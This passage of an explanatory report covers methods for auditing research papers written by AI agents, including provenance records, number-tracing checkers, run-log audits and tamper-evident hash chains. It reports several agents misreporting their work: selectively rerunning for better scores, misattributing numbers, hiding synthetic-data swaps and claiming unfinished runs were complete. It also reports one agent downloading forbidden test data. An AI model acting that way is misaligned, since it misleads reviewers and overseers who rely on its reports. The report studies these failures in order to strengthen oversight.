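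A few agents working on one task give little evidence of how common selective reporting is. In *Into the Unknown*, the official judge found fault with only 5% of the items on selective reporting. This figure may be too low, because a judge can compare a number with a log more easily than it can work out why an agent ran something twice.

Some agents voluntarily disclose their own errors. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents in 35 laboratories could publish studies on a shared server. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. The agents reviewed each other's studies and kept a ledger that linked reported numbers to output files. Either practice may have encouraged them to be candid.

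### Made-up references

Outsiders can count fabricated references without access to the authors' files. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who audited nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited at least one work that did not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

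Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only if they could not find it in any of four databases, including Google Scholar, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. If the cited work existed but the reference had the wrong identifier, they called it an error. When people checked a sample of the system's verdicts, 91% were correct. According to Practical Neurology, the true rate of fabrication could be higher than one in 277, because the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fabricated references it had missed.

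These figures cover open-access biomedical papers in general, and agents wrote at most some of them. The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, but the audit could not establish the cause. Paper mills, which sell fake papers, or deliberate misconduct by authors could also explain it. Even if AI produced all the fabricated references, the audit found them in only about one in 350 AI-assisted papers, assuming Kobak's estimate that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had AI help also holds for open-access ones.

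How serious a made-up reference is depends on how the paper uses it. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* points out that citations are not usually data, so inventing one would not normally count as fabrication under misconduct rules. The article proposes an exception for papers in which citations function as data. A review that counts the studies for and against a treatment would be an example, because an invented study changes the result.

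### What a reader could have noticed

The made-up references were the easiest errors for a reader to catch, because searching for a title takes about a minute and needs no cooperation from the authors. Yet *Fabricated citations*, the letter reporting *The Lancet* audit, identifies 2,810 published papers with at least one fabricated reference. Presumably no editor or reviewer looked up those references before publication.

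In InnovationEval, a close reader of Fable's write-up could have noticed the passing mention of reruns and asked how many there were. Nothing in Sol's write-up would have prompted a similar question. A specialist might have recognised that the agents' methods were not new, but would have needed the transcript to learn that Astra had searched for SDPO by name.

Most misattributed numbers look ordinary. A reader might have questioned the fidelity of 0.9992 if the same paper gave an identical figure for the baseline. One agent reported an encoder's result as 0.1000, and the best match in its files was a configuration setting. That number is suspiciously round, but real results sometimes are too, so a reader could only ask where it came from.

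Readers who also had the code could have found some of the 90 mismatches between papers and code by spending hours on it. If the paper still described the original plan, the four experiments that Claude Fable 5 never ran would have been easier to notice, because their results would have been missing from the tables.

Lee and colleagues asked scientists to review AI-written papers as they would for a journal. The scientists listed 133 major weaknesses, and one complained that the findings did not add up to a story. Expert readers can judge much about the quality of an argument from the paper alone, but they cannot tell from it whether an agent that reported 400 epochs of training stopped at 320.

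## Tracing a claim to the run that produced it

Having an agent's files is not enough to check its paper. For example, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the suspiciously round 0.1000 from the last section 24 times in the agent's files. A reader who wants to check the result has to know which of the 24 it came from, if any. Unless the agent recorded this as it worked, somebody has to infer it afterwards.

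### The PROV model

The best-known format for such records is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of anything, from a painting to a web page, in terms of entities, activities and agents:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset, a file or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. Training a model is an activity.
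- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software, so an AI agent is one kind of PROV agent.

PROV joins entities, activities and agents with named links. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an entity "was attributed to" an agent. PROV can also record that an activity "was associated with" an agent, and that one agent "acted on behalf of" another. The links point back in time, so a reader can start from the finished product and follow them to its origins.

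W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The chart's provenance record shows that Derek, acting on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc, made figures grouped by region from a government dataset and a list of regions, then drew the chart from those figures. From this record, Betty can tell which files to compare and whom to ask.

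PROV's rule that software counts as an agent is compatible with ICMJE's rule that software can't be an author, because under PROV whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

### From the dataset to the sentence

A PROV record for the sentence that reports the imaginary paper's 81%, simplified to a single training run, might look like this:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Who did it |
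|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Nothing recorded | Three sentences of instructions | Researcher |
| Cleaning the data | Instructions, original web pages, cleaning script | Cleaned dataset | AI agent |
| Training the model | Cleaned dataset, training script, settings | Trained model | AI agent |
| Repairing the scoring script | First version of the script, crash message | Second version, which skips blank answers | AI agent |
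| Scoring the model | Trained model, exam, second version of the script | Result file | AI agent |
| Drafting the abstract | Result file, agent's notes | Draft sentence | AI agent |
| Rewriting the abstract | Draft sentence | Published sentence | Researcher |

The AI agent acted on behalf of the researcher throughout. The researcher did two of the seven steps, and neither involved measuring anything.

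Unlike the contributor-role statement and the AI disclosure, this record shows a reviewer which run produced the number and that the script skips blanks because an earlier version crashed. PROV records can also include times. If these showed that the agent had opened a file of scores before it changed the script, the reviewer would have good reason to examine the change more closely.

But following the links back from the sentence would not lead the reviewer to the 54 runs that the paper left out, because the sentence doesn't depend on them. To make those runs visible, the record would have to include an activity for choosing what to report, and show that this activity used the results of every run.

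A record can also be too coarse. Suppose a sentence gives 81% as the overall score, but 81% is really the pharmacology score. If the record links the sentence only to the file that contains both scores, the chain still looks correct. To reveal the mistake, the record would have to treat each number in the file as a separate entity.

Recording a model's decision takes more detail than PROV provides by default. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists what a reader may need to interpret the decision, including the model's version, the exact input, the settings, the rule for turning output into action, and the action that followed. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to record AI agents' prompts, responses and decisions.

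The agent's own explanation of a decision is weaker evidence than the rest of the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between links that the software logs automatically, links that a person or model infers later, and links that the agent merely declares. If the agent wrote that it skipped blanks because they were formatting errors, the log proves that it wrote this, but its real reason could have been different.

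### Measuring whether the evidence supports the claims

PROV describes how an item was made, which may be weak evidence of whether the item is true. Wang and colleagues point out that PROV has no link for "supports" or "contradicts", because these relations depend on comparing the content of two items.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, show why tracing claims matters with a paper by The AI Scientist, an early system for automating research. The system tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The paper still claimed improved efficiency. Independent evaluators had to spend hours going through the code and logs to work out what had happened. A complete PROV record would have led them to the right files sooner, but it would not have marked the result as contradicting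 the claim.

In February 2026 Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard for research agents, mainly those that search the literature and write reports. The agent would build a graph that connects its sources to its reasoning steps and its reasoning steps to its claims. Each link would have a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link would also have a strength between 0 and 1. An agent would count as auditable if checking its claims took far less effort than producing them. The standard has four measures:

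> coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims
>
> soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
>
> contradiction transparency = conflicts the agent reported / conflicts between its sources
>
> audit effort = minutes experts spent checking a sample of claims / claims in the sample

Coverage and soundness can differ a lot. If every sentence cites a real paper but half the papers are about something else, coverage could be perfect while soundness is 50%. To calculate soundness, a person or a language model scores how strongly each source implies the claim that cites it, then counts the scores above a threshold.

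In the paper's worked example, an agent reads four sources on whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents, and makes three claims. An agent that goes straight from sources to claims gets 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and zero for contradiction transparency, because it hides two conflicts. An agent that records its reasoning and reports the conflicts scores 1.0 on all three. (The figure and the main text explain the 0.25 differently. According to the figure, one citation in four was valid, which fits the formula. The text instead says that one claim in four had a complete path, although there are only three claims.)

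The example is an illustration, and Rasheed and colleagues report no experiment testing whether the measures pick out trustworthy papers. Contradiction transparency looks like the hardest measure to use, because an auditor must first find all the conflicts, which is much of the work of reviewing the literature.

It also counts only conflicts among the sources that the agent retrieved. One of DesignWrite's hormone reviews could have done well on this measure if its writer had never retrieved the Women's Health Initiative trial. Its coverage and soundness would also have been excellent if every sentence had been linked to a real study that supported it. The measures test only whether a report is faithful to its sources.

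Audit effort, the time it takes to check a claim, would be the most useful measure to a busy reviewer, but measuring it requires paying experts to do timed checks. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind each claim as a cheaper substitute. This count could reward an agent for leaving steps out of its record, since a shorter path would look easier to check.

### Tagging numbers as the agent writes

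The simplest way to trace results from an agent's own experiments is to record the source of each number when the agent writes it down. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes linking every reported number to the version of the code, the random seed, the software environment, the logs, the outputs and a hash of the data (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change). A claim without this support would fail an approval step before entering the paper.

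*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that, as it drafts a paper, tags each sentence containing a number with a line of the experiment log. A program then checks the number against that line. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in a hardware name, and at most four were real mismatches.

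This 98% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the program accepts any difference of up to 5%, so a reported 81% would match a logged 78%. The program also can't check whether the tag points to the right line. An agent that confused its method with the baseline could tag the baseline's line, and the numbers would match. ScientistOne has other safeguards against this, including a check that the headline score is the one from the best run.

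These safeguards probably help. Meng and colleagues reran the code behind papers from five systems to see whether they got the reported scores. All 12 of the ScientistOne papers they could test passed, compared with five of 12 from AI Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist. In one failure, the run that AI Scientist-v2 had selected as its solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation (a run with part of the method removed to see how much that part mattered). The model writing the paper had received summaries from every stage and used a better score than the selected run's. In another paper, it made the same kind of mistake but reported a score that was too low.

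ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper. This makes the paper easier to read, but a journal's reviewer would lose the links unless the authors released them separately.

### A checker for finished papers

Most papers never had tags, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that works from the paper and the agent's files alone. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. It handles each number in four steps:

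1. **Extract the number.** The checker reads the paper's LaTeX source and takes numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips plain whole numbers because most are counts or years. It also collects the words around each number or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. **Find candidate sources.** It searches logs and result files for values that round to the reported number, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because typing a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside long lists of raw data.
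3. **Score the context.** It compares the words around the number with the labels attached to each candidate, such as the name of a column, and keeps the best score.
4. **Calibrate against decoys.** It repeats the search with ten false values, which differ from the reported one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit, in either direction.

The formula for the context score is:

> score = words in common / √(distinct words in the two sets combined × words around the number)

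The checker certifies a number only if the best candidate match in the agent's files scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys. For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. The best candidate for another number, 0.1000, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

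The imaginary 81% shows how the checker could match a number to the wrong result. Suppose the words around it are "model", "cleaned", "data", "exam" and "accuracy", and the pharmacology score has the labels "cleaned", "pharmacology" and "accuracy". They have two words in common and six distinct words between them, so the score is 2 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.37. That is well above the threshold, even though the sentence is about the whole exam. The decoys might prevent this mistake. If the model had also scored 79% in cardiology, the decoy value of 79% would match that entry and also score 0.37, so the checker would not certify the 81%.

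Such mistakes seem to be uncommon. The checker certified 85 of the 211 results that the team had labelled by hand. The annotators had judged 78 of those 85 traceable, meaning the files gave that value for the quantity the paper described, so the checker's precision was 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In papers the team had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

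The drawback is that the checker's coverage, the share of a paper's results it certifies, is low. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate it at only 23%, after adjusting for the extra certified numbers in the hand-labelled sample.

Searching the files for each reported number would find a match for every traceable result, but also for 87–95% of the unsupported ones. Most of those are misattributed, so by definition they appear in the files.

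Most of the checker's ability to catch misattribution comes from the context score, which raised precision from 77% to 92% when added to the search. The decoys did not raise precision further on the hand-labelled results, and they made the checker miss more traceable ones. But when the team fed in deliberately altered values, the decoys cut the share the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. They would therefore matter most with an agent that made numbers up.

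The team also tried using a standard language-processing tool to compare the general meaning of the words instead of looking for exact matches, but this worked worse. In a label such as "rel_l2_std", only the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from an average, and a tool built to recognise paraphrases can easily miss the difference.

### When the checker can't certify a number

In the papers kept aside for testing, the annotators found 19 of the 31 uncertified results traceable. An editor who treated "not verified" as "false" would wrongly accuse authors in most of these cases.

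Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable results that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it had found the right source, but the score fell just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and their descriptions diluted the match. In six cases, the files held many similar results with similar labels, so a decoy scored equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the true source. Agents could avoid many of these problems by giving their results descriptive labels and saving every value they calculate.

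Some agents already produce papers that are much easier to trace than others' papers. The team ran the checker on 99 papers from *Into the Unknown*. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6-Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6-Sol, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6-Astra figure comes from only four papers, because many submissions had files too large to process.

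The benchmark's AI judge rated the integrity of Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as that of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in them. The judge had only two or three criteria about tracing numbers for each paper, so it may have looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. The team checked 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers, and others were values that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. This sample is too small to show which explanation matters more.

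### A language model as verifier

A language model can do the checker's job with more understanding of what a sentence means. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the checker's three best candidates. They compared the two methods on 129 results not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable. Claude recognised 91 of the 94, and the checker certified 51.

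Precision was the same, at 89%, but Claude accepted nearly twice as many numbers, so more errors got through. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the hand-labelled sample, Claude accepted 19 and the checker accepted seven. All 19 were misattributed. Claude presumably accepted them because the values matched and the labels were roughly suitable.

The checker and Claude work best together. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. When Claude accepted a number that the checker had not certified, Claude was right 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to decide what a person should check first but not to give a final verdict. Claude also saw only the checker's three best candidates, so it could not identify the true source if the checker had not ranked it among them.

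### Whether the code matches the paper

Even when a number comes from the run that a paper names, that run may not have done what the paper describes. Shen, Wu and colleagues built ReAgent to look for such mismatches. *Beyond the Text* (September 2026) reports tests of it on papers and code from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to improve on the best published AI models.

ReAgent first reads the paper and the code without running anything. It lists each of the paper's claims with its dataset, settings, measure and reported result, then looks for the corresponding code. This can detect, for example, that a method described in the paper is missing from the code, or that a result is hard-coded.

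Next, one AI agent plans how to test the claims and another runs the experiments. The second agent may repair a file path or a software setting but may not change the method. ReAgent then gives each tested claim one of four outcomes: matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. "Blocked" means something necessary was missing or broken. In one case, the paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, while ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could not run the whole method. It recorded the claim as blocked, which was fairer than calling it wrong.

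Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of AutoSOTA's 188 projects. They excluded 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and 13 because the report or the code was missing. Three authors checked the 96 by hand, with help from AI models, to establish the right answers. They found at least one conflict between paper and code in 28 projects. The most common problem, found in ten projects, was code that differed substantially from the method described. Test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning in seven projects.

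The hand audit also found that 33 projects could reproduce their reported numbers, but the code matched the paper in only 25 of them. Someone who reran the other eight would have got the reported numbers and probably been satisfied. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code.

ReAgent's verdicts agreed with the hand audit on both the code and the results in 71% of projects, compared with 35% for Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which had the same materials. ReAgent was clearly better, but its verdicts would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Its published error rates imply that it flagged conflicts between paper and code in 39 projects and 16 of these were false alarms. It was 78% accurate on this part of the test, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 71%, because most of the projects had no conflict.

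For the imaginary paper, ReAgent might notice that the scoring script skipped blank answers if the text said that the exam score covered all 1,000 questions. If the text didn't mention blank answers, it would not conflict with the code, and a reviewer would still have to recognise that skipping them was a bad idea.

### Bad experiments and interpretive claims

A correctly traced number can still come from a bad experiment. If 300 of the exam questions were in the training data, every link from the cleaned dataset to the 81% could be accurate, and the checker might certify the number. Even then, the trace would show a suspicious reviewer exactly which dataset to search for exam questions. But it would be only as trustworthy as the files behind it, which the next section covers.

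Claims that interpret results are the hardest to trace. The imaginary paper might conclude that cleaning training data makes small models better at medicine. No single run produced that conclusion, because it depends on six runs, one exam, and the assumption that a multiple-choice exam measures what people mean by being good at medicine.

Meng and colleagues want readers to be able to verify the reasoning that leads from numbers and descriptions of methods to each conclusion. Anyone can check a claim such as "outperforms the baseline by 5%" by recalculating it from two scores. They leave qualitative observations out of their scheme because checking them takes expertise or subjective judgement. Even so, some of the papers their system wrote described solutions with phrases such as "near-optimal". The system's verifier did not fully catch these phrases, and an automated reviewer marked them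 down.

A record could still list everything that bears on an interpretive claim, including results that count against it. A reviewer of the imaginary paper could then see that cleaning helped in pharmacology and perhaps did little in surgery. Two reviewers with the same complete record could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to being better at medicine.

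## Run logs: who keeps them and what auditors find in them

A run log records a project's commands, file changes and outputs in the order they happened. A complete log of the imaginary project would show all 60 runs and the crash that led to the change to the scoring script, even if the final files didn't.

### Hidden choices in two automated research systems

Some of the best evidence that logs help auditors comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two systems that do machine learning research and write it up (*The more you automate, the less you see*, 2026). They released their first results in September 2025.

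The team invented a research problem so that the models could not have been trained on it. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place, an even number of squares, and a triangle before the first circle. The systems had to find a method for predicting which rows the rule accepts, run the experiments and write a paper. The team looked for four pitfalls along the way.

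One problem was choosing easy tests. The team offered each system 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and had it pick four. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever they were. AI Scientist-v2 chose fairly evenly across the difficulty levels when it saw only the datasets, with 18% of its choices at the easiest level. That share rose to 47% when the list also gave the best known score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

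Another was data leakage, where information about the test answers gets into training. The team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a method that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system seemed to have used the test answers in training. But AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with artificial data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither. According to its logs, it used artificial data to make training or prototyping faster.

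The team also gave the systems two equally good measures of accuracy, and arranged the test labels so that one came out higher. A system that picked measures to flatter its method would report only the higher one. Neither system did this consistently, but their choices weren't sensible either. Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure on the list in half of its 40 runs, and usually reported both when the team reversed the order. In 16 of its 40 runs, AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure and used something else, such as training loss.

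The clearest problem was how the systems chose which result to report. Machine learning researchers should compare methods on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. The team gave each system five candidate projects, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The swap would have made no difference if the systems had ignored test scores, but Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% after it. AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

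Both systems show the test scores to the language model that chooses among the candidates, so their developers could probably fix this by hiding the scores from it. A reader of the finished paper would see one good test score and no sign of the other four candidates.

Both systems are now old, and some of the failures may be specific to these two programs. In this study, AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Later evidence is consistent with these results but doesn't replicate them. The reviewers in *FARS* (2026) checked the claims in AI-written papers against code, logs and raw outputs, and found numbers they couldn't trace and code that didn't match the paper. In InnovationEval, the agents that reran their training to look for better scores were also much newer.

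### What logs added to an audit

The team then built an auditor, a language model instructed to recognise one pitfall at a time. For each pitfall they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. Some flaws were too rare to supply enough examples, so the team added them by hand. To create data leakage, for instance, they changed a project's code so the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

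The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. These are the results from September 2025:

| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flawed projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
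| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting on test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the paper alone. The version that Luo and colleagues published in October 2026 adds a fifth pitfall, undisclosed changes to the dataset. In that version, the auditor's accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

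It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the logs, because the auditor always got them with the code. The code alone would probably have been enough to catch training data that included the test data. It might not have been enough to catch selective reporting, since the final code need not contain any trace of the results the system dropped.

The auditor's task was also easier than a journal auditor's would be, because the flaw to look for was known in advance. Luo and colleagues warn that the auditor may not generalise to subtler flaws or to ones that leave no trace in the logs.

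### False alarms when flaws are rare

Half of the projects in this audit were flawed. When flaws are rarer, a larger share of the auditor's flags are false alarms. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 50 of which have a particular flaw. With logs and code, the auditor would flag 78.3% of those 50, or about 39. It would also flag 30% of the 950 papers without the flaw, which is 285. Only 39 of the 324 flagged papers, or 12%, would have the flaw.

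The general formula is:

> share of flagged papers that are flawed = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of papers that are flawed, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of flawed papers the auditor flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of sound papers it flags. When the auditor saw only the paper, its TPR was 47.0% and its FPR was 44.3%.

| Share of all papers with the flaw | Share of flagged papers with the flaw, paper alone | Share of flagged papers with the flaw, with logs and code |
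|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 72% |
| 20% | 21% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% |

Checking for several pitfalls makes this worse. If the auditor's mistakes on the four are independent, about 77% of papers with none of the pitfalls would still get at least one flag.

Flaws may be common in papers written by agents. *Into the Unknown* reports that 114 of 135 papers failed the integrity check, and at a rate close to that, most flags would be right. False alarms are a bigger problem for a journal that screens every submission, or for anyone looking for a rare problem such as sabotage.

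Auditors have also improved since 2025. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the share of errors that AI checkers find in policy evaluation research. The first reasoning models found around 30%, and the best model 18 months later, in July 2026, found 99%. But finding more flaws does little to reduce false alarms. Suppose 5% of papers are flawed. If the Carnegie Mellon auditor caught 99% of those but still flagged 30% of sound papers, only 15% of its flags would be right. With the same share of flawed papers, an auditor that caught 78.3% of them would have to cut its false positive rate to about 4% for half of its flags to be right.

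A recent audit of astrophysics shows how false alarms can waste people's time. A widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published papers. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of them, as Durrett (2026) reports in *In defense of astrophysics*. The first supposed error was a paper's statement that its simulations agreed with observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous but backed by evidence. He checked too few to show how many of the 872 are false alarms, but Durrett complains that people have ended up spending their time fixing the AI's errors.

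Auditors can make mistakes even when they have access to the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project to reproduce papers from ICML. The project's organisers claimed that one result was wrong, but had to withdraw the claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

Auditors can also pass a result they should have questioned. In another study, AI agents tried to reproduce results in social science. When the necessary materials were missing, some agents returned the number printed in the paper. An editor who received that number would think the result had held up. An audit therefore needs its own run log, from which the editor could see that the agent never ran the analysis.

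### Records that an auditor can search

A log is of little use if nobody can find the answers in it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed to leave records that are easy to search. The system works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis through a series of queries. After each query it saves a checkpoint that includes the agents' conversations, the results so far and the settings. It also saves successive versions of the code, labelled by round and query.

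The team compared these records with those of two other systems that had done the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. Kosmos, another automated research system, had left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and outputs. A general-purpose coding agent had put everything in one large folder.

Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. They did this five times for each system, with different claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then had to identify the corrupted claims using that system's records.

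Each auditor's score is its F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were corrupted with the share of corrupted claims that were flagged. A perfect auditor scores 1. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and lower with Kosmos's and the coding agent's, where weaker auditors fell further behind it. Without any records, it scored 0.27 on DiscoveryAgent's reports, 0.14 on Kosmos's and 0.32 on the coding agent's. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model presumably flagged few claims when it had nothing to check them against.

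The errors that auditors missed show why run logs need to be well organised. One corrupted claim from Kosmos gave the data's coverage in one band of light as 58.7%, when it was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary file pointed to another file that held the true value. In the coding agent's report, the team had deleted a warning that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the folder, scattered across separate experiments.

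Queen and colleagues built one of the three systems they compared, and the claims differed between systems. They had other language models rate how hard each corruption was to detect, and DiscoveryAgent still led after they adjusted for these ratings. The auditor checked only whether a report agreed with its records, so the result does not measure the quality of the research.

The team also ran a study in which eight people each had an hour to review a paper containing 36 inserted errors. Four got the paper and the code, and could not use AI. The other four also got the checkpoints and an AI auditor to question. On average, people with the AI auditor found 3.5 of the errors, and people without it found 0.25. The difference is large, but four people per group is too few to measure it precisely. The study also can't show how much the checkpoints helped, because the AI might have found most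 of the errors from the code.

The most convincing example was unplanned and came from a project on protein mutations, in which DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data that its instructions had told it to avoid. An AI auditor traced the data to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the project to the end of round five, tightened the restrictions and resumed. With only the final files, they might not have noticed the problem, or might have had to start again.

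### Four kinds of record

An auditor needs to know who wrote a record and who could have changed it since. In the imaginary project, the change to the scoring script could appear in four kinds of record:

| Record | What an auditor might find | Who could change it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | "Fixed a formatting problem in the scoring script" | The agent or the researcher |
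| The files the agent leaves | A script that skips blank answers | The agent or the researcher |
| A log kept by the surrounding software | The crash, the edit and the time of each | Whoever controls the software |
| A log sealed by a third party | The same entries, with a fingerprint held elsewhere | Nobody, once the third party has the fingerprint |

The agent's summary is the easiest record to read but the weakest evidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, mistakenly reported in such a summary that all its planned runs were complete. Files are better evidence because an auditor can run the code, but they show only what the agent kept.

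The software surrounding a model, which passes its commands to the computer and returns the results, can record a command whether or not the model would have mentioned it. These records are especially valuable with language models because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time, as Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inspectable AI for Science*. If nobody logged the original answer, running the model again may not recover it.

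But the people with the most to lose from an unflattering log often control the software that keeps it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that an agent's activity and the record of it currently come from the same source, so a faulty or compromised agent can omit or invent entries. A researcher could also edit the log afterwards, as the Carnegie Mellon team did, for good reasons, to create examples of data leakage.

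Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can properly check a claim about an agent until the claim specifies which records would settle it and who writes them. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one such email, but the log of the separate server that issues permissions has none for that email. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim, whatever the agent's own log shows.

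The same approach would work for the 60 runs. Suppose the agent's log lists six runs and the researcher says it is complete. If the runs took place on a university's computing cluster, the cluster has its own list of jobs, which neither the researcher nor the agent can edit. An auditor who compared the two lists would find the missing 54.

### How a hash chain seals a log

A third party can seal a log without reading it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. A chain of three entries might look like this (with made-up hashes, since real ones are much longer):

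| Entry | What happened | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, run 1 started | None | a41 |
| 2 | 11:47, run 1 scored 74% | a41 | 7c9 |
| 3 | 11:50, run 2 started | 7c9 | e05 |

The software calculates each hash from the entry's text and the previous hash. If someone later changes the 74% in entry 2 to 81%, entry 2 will have a different hash, say 3b8, but entry 3 will still contain the old hash, 7c9. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that the chain breaks there. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain of this kind for AI agents, in which editing any record invalidates every later link.

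This isn't enough on its own, because someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash and produce a new chain with no breaks. But the new chain would end in a different hash, so an outsider who already holds the original last hash, e05, would see that the two don't match.

That outsider could be a journal or a timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) mentions two established precedents. One is a standard for trusted timestamps, and the other is Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A researcher who hands over the last hash only on the day of submission could have rewritten the entire log that morning. Sending a hash every hour during the project would leave much less opportunity for this.

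Hashes also help keep logs confidential. Logs can contain unpublished ideas or private data that a researcher may have good reason not to show a reviewer. Binkyte and colleagues used hashes in place of the text of their own exchanges with a language model, to hide their identities during peer review. If a dispute arose later, they could show the original text to an investigator, who could check that it produced the same hashes.

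### Signatures and commit labels

Software developers already use signed attestations for a similar purpose. An attestation is a statement about how something was made, and its digital signature shows whose key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. For example, a build service that turns source code into a program can sign a statement that gives the program's hash, the version of the source code and the build steps. Someone who downloads the program can then check that it came from that source.

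A computing cluster could do the same for research by signing a statement that a result file with a certain hash came from running a certain script on a certain dataset. If the agent had typed 81% into an empty cell after a crash, the altered file would have no signed statement.

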